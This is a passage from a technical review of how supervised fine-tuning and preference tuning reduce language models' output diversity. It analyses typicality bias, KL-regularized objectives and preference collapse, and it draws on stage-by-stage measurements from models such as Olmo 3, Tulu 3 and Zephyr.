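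The KL penalty normally uses the SFT model's probabilities, while researchers measure familiarity with a base model's. Using p₀ for both assumes that SFT hasn't changed the distribution. Suppose a base model gives the four jokes probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and SFT evens them out to 25% each. A typicality bias with α equal to β would then restore the base model's percentages. Preference tuning would have narrowed the SFT model's answers, but the final model would be as varied as the base model. The prediction that tuning leaves a model narrower than its base model therefore depends on how SFT changed the distribution.

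### A coefficient measured per token

The HelpSteer estimate of α, 0.57, applies to the average log-probability per token, so it cannot go unchanged into this formula, which uses the total. At β = 0.1 it would give γ = 6.7 and raise the first joke's share to 87%. It would also imply that annotators practically never choose a 200-token answer over a 100-token one, because if both averaged a log-probability of −1 per token, the shorter answer's reward would be 57 points higher.

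For responses of equal length, the correction is to divide by the number of tokens n:

γ = 1 + 0.57 / (n × β)

At β = 0.1, this gives an exponent of about 3.9 for an answer of two tokens, 1.3 for one of 20 tokens and 1.03 for one of 200. The table above shows that an exponent of 1.03 has almost no effect on four answers with similar probabilities. If the responses differ in length, their exponents also differ, so no single γ describes the change.

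Typicality bias can matter for long answers as well as short ones, because long responses can differ far more in total probability. Suppose one response is more typical than another by 0.5 nats (units of natural logarithm) per token, which makes its tokens about 1.65 times as probable on average. The reward differs by 0.57 × 0.5, or 0.285, and at β = 0.1 the bias multiplies the odds of the more typical response by exp(2.85), or about 17. This factor is the same for a slogan and a story because the calculation does not depend on length.

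An exponent close to 1 can still change the odds by a factor of 17 because the reference model's probabilities for two individual texts can be very far apart. With 200 tokens, a gap of 0.5 nats per token adds up to 100 nats, so the reference model gives the typical text about 10⁴³ times the probability of the other, and multiplying that by 17 makes little difference. The factor matters more when comparing groups of texts. There may be so many more unusual stories than conventional ones that the reference model still writes an unusual story half the time, even though each has a minute probability. If every conventional story is more typical by 0.5 nats per token, the factor of 17 applies to the two groups as a whole, and the share of conventional stories rises from 50% to 95%.

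A gap of this size is common in the HelpSteer data. The published coefficient and odds ratio imply that the difference in log-probability between matched responses had a standard deviation of about 0.62 nats per token under Llama 3.1 405B. The coefficient is less certain than the gap, since some of it probably reflects quality, so the table gives the share of conventional stories if all of the coefficient is typicality bias and if only a quarter of it is.

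| β | All of the coefficient is bias | A quarter is bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 81% |

These percentages are calculated from published figures, and no experiment has measured them. The calculation assumes that both kinds of story are equal in quality and length, that the reward model learns the bias at full strength on the Bradley-Terry scale, and that training reaches the ideal policy. The results suggest that the proposed mechanism could produce anything from a negligible shift to near-total dominance by one kind of story, depending on β and on how much of the HelpSteer coefficient reflects bias.

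### Amplification of any preference

This mechanism amplifies a preference for unusual text just as readily as one for typical text. Xiao and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which a minority's preferences have almost no effect on the policy. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the ideal policy's odds between them are the odds in people's preferences raised to the power 1/β. A 70/30 preference stays at 70/30 when β = 1, but becomes 99.98/0.02, or odds of about 4,800 to 1, when β = 0.1.

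When the reference model favours one answer, even β = 1 does not reproduce people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the tuned policy gives it 37% of the time when the reference model gives it 20% of the time, and 90% of the time when the reference model gives it 80% of the time. Xiao and colleagues also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence (the broad family that includes KL) does not remove the reference model's influence.

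They checked how uneven real reference models are by sampling pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. Within most pairs, the reference model gave one response nearly all of the combined probability, which they suspect is due to differences in length. The reward model's preferences were spread much more evenly. These probabilities are for exact texts, so, as with the conventional and unusual stories, a huge ratio between two of them does not mean that the model has almost stopped expressing one of the ideas.

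Whether a policy should reproduce a 70/30 split is also debatable. Always giving the majority's answer has a 70% chance of pleasing a random user who asks once, while giving each answer in proportion to its support has only a 58% chance (0.7² + 0.3²). Collapse is therefore a reasonable result for an objective that scores one answer at a time. But the 30% of users who prefer the other answer never get it, and anyone who asks repeatedly hoping for something different sees the same answer each time.

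How much a given β amplifies a preference also depends on the scale of the learned rewards. Xiao and colleagues point out that these rewards are often badly scaled, in which case dividing them by β may bring them closer to people's real preferences. A β of 0.1 enormously amplifies a 70/30 preference only if the reward model has represented that preference at the correct scale.

### A concentrated target

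*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* asks what the policy would look like if training worked perfectly. For any two answers, the ideal policy satisfies

log(p(y₁) / p(y₂)) = log(p₀(y₁) / p₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

The first term on the right comes from the reference model and the second from the reward. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability and β is 0.001, a value the paper calls common, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A better optimisation algorithm would only reach this distribution more accurately, because the objective specifies it. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence in the penalty changes the shape of the target distribution but does not reliably make it diverse.

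If the better answer is also the rarer one, the two terms favour different answers, and β determines which term has more influence. In the paper's example, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1. The reference model makes the common answer about 6.7 times as probable as the rarer one. The ideal policy gives them equal probability only when β is about 0.13. At β = 0.15 it favours the common answer slightly, at 0.10 it favours the rarer one by about 1.8 to 1, and at 0.01 it gives the rarer one nearly all the probability.

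Strong optimisation can therefore make a policy less conventional. Suppose that half of a model's jokes are conventional, with a reward of 0, and the other half are odd. One in ten of the odd jokes is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the rest are weak, with a reward of −0.5. At β = 1, the share of conventional jokes rises to 55%, because the odd jokes are worse on average. At β = 0.1, it falls below 0.1%, and the policy narrows to the excellent odd jokes because they have the highest reward.

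*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes a related theory of sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes. In that theory, whether optimisation makes endorsement more or less common depends on the covariance between endorsement and the learned reward across the base model's responses. To a first approximation, endorsement becomes more common if endorsing responses have a higher average reward. By the same reasoning, light optimisation makes responses more typical if typical ones score better on average, whether annotators like familiarity or dislike the mistakes in less typical text. A rise in typicality during training therefore does not by itself show that annotators have a typicality bias.

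*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and that the policy reaches the exact optimum. According to the paper, the approximations in deployed systems could change how much they amplify sycophancy. The formulas for typicality bias and preference collapse rely on much the same assumptions.

### When the rewards are exactly equal

The ideal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the reference model's proportions, whatever the value of β, as in the earlier example of an 80/20 split. It therefore narrows the choice among good answers only if their rewards differ.

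Typicality bias creates such a difference, and on every prompt it favours the answer that was already common. Ordinary errors in a reward model also create differences, but Zhang and colleagues' formula omits them because its noise term is the same for every response to a prompt. At β = 0.1, an error that raises one joke's reward by 0.3 multiplies its odds by about 20. Such errors would narrow the answers to each prompt, but the favoured answer would sometimes be common and sometimes rare, and reward models with independent errors would favour different answers. Typicality bias fits better with the finding that models from different companies converge on oak trees and rivers, although shared pretraining data and shared errors could also contribute.

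In experiments with equal rewards, models have narrowed more than the ideal policy predicts. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, was asked to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random. Either number in the correct format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer. Most, but evidently not all, settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. No annotator had expressed a preference for either number, and the ideal policy would have kept both in their original ratio, so the collapse must have come from the training process.

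Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They study a policy that chooses directly among a few outcomes and learns by small steps that increase its average reward. An outcome's advantage, a, is its reward minus the policy's current average. The ratio between two outcomes then changes over time t according to

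rate of change of log(p₁ / p₂) = p₁ × a₁ − p₂ × a₂

A policy learns more from outcomes it produces often, so each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets a larger update and grows at a faster relative rate. This makes it still more common, which increases its next update.

Suppose a policy answers 1 on 30% of attempts and 2 on 20%, and gives an invalid answer on the other 50%. Both numbers earn a reward of 1, and invalid answers earn 0. Solving the equation numerically shows that by the time invalid answers have fallen to 1%, the ratio of 1s to 2s has risen from 1.5 to more than 4. As the policy learned to avoid invalid answers, its initial preference for 1 also grew stronger.

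Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable even with equal rewards, but their equation has limits. If every outcome earns the same reward, each advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. The feedback requires some worse outcomes, as in the example, and weakens as they disappear. The theorem also covers only average reward, without a KL penalty. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model's proportions, and at the exact optimum it preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers. Sinha and colleagues say that the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse and needs careful tuning. In practice, when β is very small, the penalty may be too weak to restore the ratio before training ends.

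Their simulations support the idea that training can narrow a policy's behaviour even when the reward doesn't favour one option over another. A policy moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled answers at a time, put most of the policy's probability in one region, even with a bonus for random exploration.

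This feedback loop usually favours whichever answer was common at the start, so it would produce many of the same winners as typicality bias. DPO could help separate the two explanations because it trains on fixed pairs, so a common answer does not receive extra updates merely because the policy keeps producing it. If DPO and reinforcement learning on the same preferences narrowed a model's answers equally, the feedback loop would be a less likely explanation.

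Training on realistic chat requests has reduced diversity much less than these formulas might suggest. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* also reports on Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model trained on user requests with a reward model from the Skywork family. Under two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of functionally distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error, and the variety of n-grams increased. Earlier tuning may already have narrowed the starting model, and training presumably stopped well short of the ideal policy. Still, a formula that allows a ratio of 10⁴³ is of very little help in predicting how much diversity a particular training run will lose.

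### Training on one-sided preferences

A better test of amplification would control the preference in the data and then observe its effect on the policy. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) did this with disagreements about values. They used 2,953 questions from the CDEval dataset, each describing an everyday decision with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individual choice versus obligations to a group.

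For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, for twelve runs per setting. They tested the models on questions held out of training, including every question about work and family. In the RLHF version, they first trained reward models on 219 to 254 comparisons each, then optimised Llama 3.1 against them. One set of comparisons always favoured the chosen side. The researchers flipped the labels on a random 25% of the questions in a second set and 45% in a third.

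The table shows how often the trained side's answer was the more probable of the two when the prompt expressed no preference. Because the researchers trained in both directions, the average before training was 50%. (Dierking and colleagues write β as its reciprocal, so their strongest setting of 1,000 appears as 0.001.)

| Labels | Strong penalty (β = 0.2) | Weak penalty (β = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
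| All favour one side | 52% | 92% |
| 25% flipped | 58% | 93% |
| 45% flipped | 47% | 70% |

With a weak penalty, reversing a quarter of the labels made no visible difference. Much of the amplification had already happened in the reward models. Those trained on the 75/25 data scored the majority's side higher on at least 83% of unseen questions in every dimension, and usually on more than 95%. Because the labels were flipped on random questions while the favoured value recurred across all questions, the reward models learned the value and treated the flipped labels as noise.

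Typicality bias could spread in the same way. A preference for one joke affects only one prompt, but a slight preference for familiar text would appear in comparisons on every subject, so a reward model might learn it even if individual judgements were noisy.

With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward models learned very little. Their median gap between the two answers was 0.01 or less, although a 55% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.20 on the Bradley-Terry scale. At β = 0.2, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by 1.05. At β = 0.001, it multiplies them by about 22,000, which helps to explain how such a small gap still changed the policy. Even the reward models trained on unanimous labels had median gaps of only 0.08 to 0.50, so a β of 0.001 was less extreme in this experiment than it would be with properly scaled rewards.

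As the theory predicts, models trained with the strong penalty (β = 0.1) ended on the original model's favoured side on four of the six dimensions, whichever side the researchers had rewarded. With weaker penalties, models usually ended on the rewarded side, even where the original model had leaned the other way.

These percentages count how often the trained answer is the more probable one, so they do not measure mode collapse directly. A model that gave the trained answer 51% of the time on every question would score 100%. The RLHF results also depend on how the researchers tested the models. They trained on full sentences but scored the letters A and B, and at β = 0.001 the models put only 41% of their probability on those two letters. Scoring the full sentences gave 96.5% for the unanimous labels, and answers in the models' own words also moved steadily towards the trained side as the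 penalty weakened. But about a third of those answers were malformed at the weakest penalties, and each setting had only one training run.

### Whether the other view is still available

A model with a strong default may still give a different answer on request. Dierking and colleagues call this in-context steerability. They told each model to answer according to one side's principle, then the other's, and counted a question as steerable only if the model complied both times.

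SFT on the one-sided answers reduced Llama 3.1's steerability from 88% of held-out questions to 0.9%, and the model chose the trained side whichever side the prompt requested. It also became worse at recognising which answer expressed a given principle, and the share of questions where it could do this for both sides fell from 76% to 11%. After DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest penalty and fell below 25% with the weakest, although the trained side had become the default almost everywhere in both cases.

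In free-form writing, the loss was much smaller. An AI judge rated how far each answer followed the instruction, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement. When the researchers asked the SFT-trained Llama models to argue for the side that training had opposed, their average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The models could still argue for that side, even though they almost never chose its answer in the multiple-choice test.

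In the free-form results for RLHF, steerability fell as training continued, but it was not lowest under the weakest penalty. Models with the weakest penalty ended with an average of 5.38, compared with 4.31 for those trained at β = 0.1. The ideal-policy formula describes only the probabilities of answers to one prompt, so it does not predict what a model will do when the prompt asks for the opposite view.

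A further round of training suggests that the models had not permanently lost the other view. The researchers trained the SFT-trained Llama models only to recognise which answer matched a stated principle. Steerability returned to 95%, though the models still gave the trained side by default on 90% of questions. The recognition prompts closely resembled the steering prompts, which may explain some of the recovery, but a model can still be capable of giving an answer that it almost never gives by default.

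The experiment is good evidence that preference-based training can turn a noisy majority into a dominant default. It is much weaker evidence about typicality, because the researchers chose which side to favour and trained in both directions. The labels favoured a value, and neither side's wording was consistently more familiar.

The same design could test typicality directly. Researchers would need sets of equally good answers, with one set of labels that favours the more typical answer by a known margin, say 59% to 41%, and another that favours the less typical answer by the same margin. If the sharpening formula is right, training on the first set of labels should narrow the policy, and training on the second should at first broaden it. If α equalled −β, γ would be zero, and a model that began by telling the four equally good coffee jokes 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time would end up telling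 each 25% of the time.

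## At which stage of training diversity is lost

If annotators' taste for typical text causes much of the lost diversity, a model's answers should become less varied during preference tuning, even if SFT has already narrowed them for other reasons. The drop during preference tuning should be largest on requests with many equally good answers, and the remaining answers should be ones the model already favoured. Some developers release a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage of training, so researchers can look for this pattern.

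### Early observations

Users noticed mode collapse in OpenAI's models before they knew how the company had trained them. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022) compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version tuned to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 kept replying that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent. When asked for a random whole number up to 100, davinci chose fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

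Janus attributed the mode collapse in text-davinci-002 to RLHF, including in the post's original title, but OpenAI had not used RLHF for that model. Janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, where a commenter pointed to OpenAI's newly released description of the method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and found cases where RLHF models were less predictable than base models.

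Mode collapse can therefore arise without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Annotators may still have contributed to it, because people chose which outputs the model would imitate. Suppose a model tells conventional and odd jokes equally often, and labelers give top marks to 30% of the conventional ones and 20% of the odd ones. If the top-rated jokes become the training set, 60% of it will be conventional. If the developer samples from the new model and repeats the process, that share rises to 69%, and to 77% after a third round. SFT on highly rated outputs can pass on the raters' taste, so it is not fully distinct from preference tuning.

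Other early studies did find a loss of diversity with human feedback. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites Kirk and colleagues (2023), who found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. It also cites Padmakumar and He (2023), who found that help from a feedback-tuned model made people's essays more alike.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*, studied variation in concepts instead of prose. They used ten open models to simulate groups of people, varying the temperature or the prompt to create different individuals. In one task, each simulated person chose the colours that went best with words such as "chalk" and "obligation". In another, they judged which animals or politicians were most alike. Models tuned on human or AI preferences generally showed either the same variation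 between individuals as their untuned or instruction-tuned counterparts or less, though Gemma was an exception on the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. No model showed as much variation as people did on colours, and only a few models without preference tuning did on similarity, so some of the gap between models and people exists before preference tuning.

### Diversity after each stage

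Three studies can be used to compare stages of training. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through three separate lines of training and tested each checkpoint on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per prompt. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked Zephyr and a smaller Tulu 3 model 200 factual questions, ten times each, and counted how many groups of similar answers resulted.

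The original scores use different units, so the table shows each one as a percentage of the base model's score. Before conversion, the embedding-based score for Tulu 3's poems fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, while Zephyr's average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 and then 8.01.

| Model | Task | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
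| Tulu 3 70B | Poems | 46% | 24% | not given |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 15 tasks | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 15 tasks | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning only | 15 tasks | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |
| Zephyr 7B | Factual questions | 93% | 86% | same as DPO |
| Tulu 3 8B | Factual questions | 95% | not measured | 98% |

In every case with a separate figure for DPO, diversity fell again at that stage, as the preference explanation predicts. SFT removed more of the original diversity than DPO in each case, though only slightly more for Zephyr.

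DPO's effect looks larger as a share of the diversity left after SFT. In Olmo 3 Instruct, SFT removed 38% of the base model's diversity, and DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37%. The proportions are also close for Tulu 3 70B (54% at SFT and 48% at DPO) and Zephyr (7% at each). Only Olmo 3 Think differs sharply, with 62% at SFT and 11% at DPO. Measuring the loss this way fits the sharpening account, in which preference tuning acts on the distribution that SFT leaves behind. But embedding distances don't measure the number of ideas exactly, so the similarity between the proportions may be partly luck.

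These falls in diversity also do not show the effect of human taste alone, because GPT-4 labelled Zephyr's preference data and GPT models judged some of the pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct.

### Why the results differ

Olmo 3 gives the clearest evidence that the data matters. Its Think and Instruct models go through the same kinds of training in the same order, but their SFT data differs. Think's consists of about 2.3 million worked solutions from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's has about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, which left little for DPO to remove.

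Instruct's starting point complicates this comparison, because developers trained it from the Think SFT model instead of the base model. Instruct therefore started at 38% of the base model's diversity. The second round of SFT raised this to 62%, which shows that SFT can broaden a model's answers as well as narrow them. DPO then lowered it to 39%. DPO may have partly undone a recent and shallow change, but no experiment has tested this. Training both lines from the base model would show whether Instruct's data alone produces the same large fall at DPO.

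In the third Olmo line, developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, using rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture. The six resulting models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. Models rewarded for code kept 88%, and the one rewarded for following instructions kept 99%. Their training had no KL penalty, which is close to the setting in which Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, so the theory is a poor guide to the size of the loss here. These models also improved less than the finished Think model. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with its 93%. A judging model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so their stories probably stayed varied because the training barely changed how they wrote them.

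Averages over 15 tasks also hide large differences between them. The table gives embedding distances for Olmo 3 Instruct on six of the tasks.

| Task | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Change at DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | −71% |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | −52% |
| Questions about contested values | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | −32% |
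| Stories | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | −18% |
| Real user requests | 0.335 | 0.129 | 0.122 | −5% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | +34% |

This pattern does not fit the preference explanation well. If the bias mainly affects choices between equally good answers, it should matter more for stories than for summaries, which have to stay close to the facts of an article. Yet DPO removed a much larger proportion of the variety in summaries. Perhaps many of the SFT model's summaries were bad and DPO removed them, or perhaps the preference data rewarded a particular format for summaries. The poems from Tulu 3 fit the prediction better, since DPO almost halved their diversity. Earlier studies cited by *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* are also divided. Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop at DPO in narrative writing, while Dang and colleagues attributed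 the loss in reasoning to SFT.

In Liu's results, the share of the diversity loss that occurs at each stage depends on the measure. Liu concludes that DPO is the main cause of collapse in Zephyr, based on the number of questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. Out of 200 questions, this happened for none with the base model, three after SFT and eight after DPO. The average number of groups fell by similar amounts at the two stages, 0.65 at SFT and 0.62 at DPO.

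The groups also depend on spelling, because Liu treated two answers as the same if they shared enough two-character sequences. A reworded answer could therefore count as a new one. For Qwen3-14B, this method put all ten answers in one group on 40% of 790 questions, while a method based on embeddings did so on 79%. Raising the limit on Qwen's answers from 40 tokens to 200 also increased Liu's average number of groups from 3.0 to 8.3 out of a possible ten.

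Liu attributes the difference between Zephyr and Tulu 3 to their training recipes, because the smaller Tulu 3 model ended up almost as varied as its base model. But Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found a clear loss of diversity in the same model family when they used embeddings to compare answers to the 100 open-ended queries from *Artificial Hivemind*. The average similarity between answers rose from 0.71 after SFT to 0.80 after DPO in an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, and from 0.73 to 0.82 in the 70-billion-parameter one. In both, the average distance between answers fell by about a third. The recipe may still matter, since that distance fell by only 13% to 15% in two Olmo 3 models, but Tulu 3 probably seemed unaffected by DPO in Liu's study because of its factual questions and character-based measure.

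### Mistakes removed and correct answers narrowed

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* also estimates how much of the loss comes from removing wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, it measures diversity among all 16 answers and among the correct ones alone. If tuning lowers diversity by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among correct ones, 60% of the loss is narrowing among correct answers and the rest comes from removing wrong ones.

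| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable requirements | 83% |
| Mathematics (three datasets) | 57–64% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Better accuracy therefore explains nearly all of the measured loss on one programming test and very little of it on instructions. The two programming results need care because general text embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. Think's correct HumanEval programs were quite alike on a measure of code structure, even though removed errors accounted for most of the loss measured with embeddings on that task.

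Narrowing among correct answers can make repeated sampling less useful. Users can sometimes improve accuracy by sampling many solutions and taking the most common final answer, but only if the samples differ. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, though Think was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. But when two models were about equally accurate on algebra problems, the one with more varied correct answers gained 15 points and the other gained 7.

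Stories have no answer key, so this method cannot show how much of their loss of diversity comes from the removal of bad stories. Some of it must, because a judging model preferred the stories from both finished Olmo models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to about 0.20. Think's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the finished model told more similar stories with a wider range of word sequences.

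### The case for an older narrowness

Fortier and colleagues argue that models learn during pretraining to give similar answers, and that later tuning only reveals or magnifies this tendency. As evidence, they report that answers to the 100 queries were already similar after SFT, with similarity above 0.7 for most queries. The queries that drew the most similar answers were also largely the same from stage to stage, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

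This comparison excludes base models because they need special prompts to answer at all, so it cannot show how much of the similarity SFT added. A similarity of 0.7 is also weaker evidence of convergence than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt. By that standard, the smaller Tulu model's SFT answers, at 0.71, were no more alike than answers with different ideas, and clear convergence appeared after DPO.

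The second piece of evidence is an experiment on metaphors. Fortier and colleagues trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, which taught it the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the examples were about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). The model still often used the same image for most of them, such as a river for time and a photograph for nostalgia. On average across the five topics, the most common image appeared in 39% of 100 metaphors.

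The researchers then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the new metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's average share rose to 69%. When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12% of later metaphors. A third version used food images, with time as a sandwich and nostalgia as a cupcake. The model never produced these images, and its previously most common images remained the most common, with an average share of 32%.

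Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it, which is too strong given their own follow-up experiment. The model did learn to use the sandwich metaphor when the training data contained five to seven copies of it. This shows that an unusual idea needs more repetition than a familiar one, but SFT could still create new favourites. SFT datasets for commercial models can contain millions of examples, and a stock phrase or a favourite character name could appear in thousands of them.

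The third experiment used base models with no further training. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B to complete metaphors after three kinds of opening. A plain opening ("Here is a metaphor about time") gave varied results, including a rubber band and a worm. The answers were much more alike when the opening included three well-known metaphors as examples, or when it started with "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot might. After the chatbot-style opening, Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its metaphors, while Olmo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%.

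Time was the most extreme topic. Across all five topics, the most common image made up an average of 41% to 46% of each base model's metaphors. In tests of finished chat models by Schaeffer and colleagues, the most common idea's share averaged 48% across twelve topics. The comparison is rough because the topics and models differ, but it suggests that a base model can be about as repetitive as a tuned one if the prompt frames the task in a certain way.

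The examples in the prompt also had a large effect. When the prompt contained three common metaphors, 82% of Llama's images for time were rivers. With three coherent but less conventional ones, the share fell to 27%, and most of the other metaphors were spread over 26 different images. The base model had evidently learned several distributions of metaphors, and the prompt helped to select one.

### The effect of chat templates

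A finished chat model normally receives its prompt in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's. A base model usually receives plain text. Many comparisons of the two therefore change the prompt format as well as the model.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the format alone by giving five tuned models the same requests with and without the template. The nine tasks included explanations, stories and book recommendations. Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Removing it raised the average embedding distance for Llama 3 8B's short stories from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the lost variety.

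One of the five models was a Tulu 3 checkpoint that had been through SFT but not preference tuning. Its short stories also became more varied without the template, with their diversity score rising from 0.39 to 0.56, so the effect does not require preference tuning. A template marks the text as an assistant's reply, much as "Sure! Happy to help" did for the base models, and both narrow the answers.

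The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the Tulu 3 SFT data in two formats. With templates in both training and use, the diversity score for longer stories was 0.42. With plain instructions in both, it was 0.53. The model trained with templates but prompted without them scored 0.55, but this mismatch hurt it on some tasks. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 24%, compared with 39% when it was prompted with the template. The model that never saw a template scored 44%, so incoherence alone does not explain its extra variety. However, its book recommendations were less varied than those of the model with templates.

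Format could also include reasoning at length before answering. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suppressed this reasoning in the Think models by inserting an empty reasoning section, and concluded that diversity did not recover. That holds for most tasks, but in the paper's detailed scores, the diversity of the finished model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Suppressing the reasoning also made summaries of news articles much worse, so some of the recovered variety may again have been bad answers.

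### What a favourite in the base model implies

The preference explanation requires the base model, or the SFT model built from it, to already produce some responses more often than others, because sharpening only widens existing gaps. If a model compared time to seven images equally often, sharpening would change nothing. Finding that a model already compared time to a river more often than to other images before preference training therefore doesn't count against typicality bias.

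The base model experiments limit how much preference tuning can explain. If the base Llama model already produces "river" 87% of the time after a chatbot's opening, most of the convergence on that metaphor can happen without annotators' preferences. Tuning may then mainly ensure that the model always writes like a chatbot, whatever the user's prompt looks like, and supervised fine-tuning alone could do this.

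To measure how much preference tuning narrows a model's answers, researchers should compare the SFT model with the preference-tuned model on the same prompt in the same template. This keeps the format constant, and the SFT model is the reference model in the formula. Fortier and colleagues made this comparison and found that the distance between answers fell by a third in Tulu 3 and by about a seventh in Olmo 3. These losses add to whatever narrowing had already happened before preference tuning.

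Neither account explains why a model's most common answer sometimes changes after tuning. Sharpening alone keeps answers in their original order, and so would a process that only revealed the base model's existing ranking. But Fortier and colleagues found that tuning sometimes changed the leading image. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002's ranking of random numbers was mostly unrelated to davinci's, although 42 often ranked near the top for both. There is no reason to think that 97 is a better random number than 42, so differences in quality cannot explain the change. Something in training must have produced the new top answer, perhaps a pattern in the examples that the model imitated.

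Recent base models may also have learned to converge from the large amount of text by tuned models now on the web. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 converged with less prompting because its pretraining data included more examples of instructions and answers. If so, some of the narrowness in recent base models could come from the preference tuning of earlier assistants. Repeating the metaphor experiment on base models trained only on text from before 2022 would test this. If those models also converged on river metaphors after a helpful opening, chatbot text could not be the cause.

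### Whether bias could arrive by imitation

The same idea applies more directly to SFT. Tuned models now write many of the answers in SFT datasets, and those that wrote answers for Olmo 3 had themselves been extensively tuned. If preference tuning had narrowed what these teacher models say, a student model trained on their answers could become narrower too. The loss of diversity would then appear at SFT, even though the bias began in the preference data used to tune the teachers.

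Fine-tuning may pass on a loss of diversity when the training samples come from models that have already lost it, but no study has tested this hypothesis directly. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* proposed an early version for text-davinci-002. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had said that the highly rated samples used to train it came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models, if any. The commenter reasoned that if some of those were RLHF models that had already collapsed, fine-tuning had only cloned their behaviour. OpenAI had not said how it trained the models that produced the samples.

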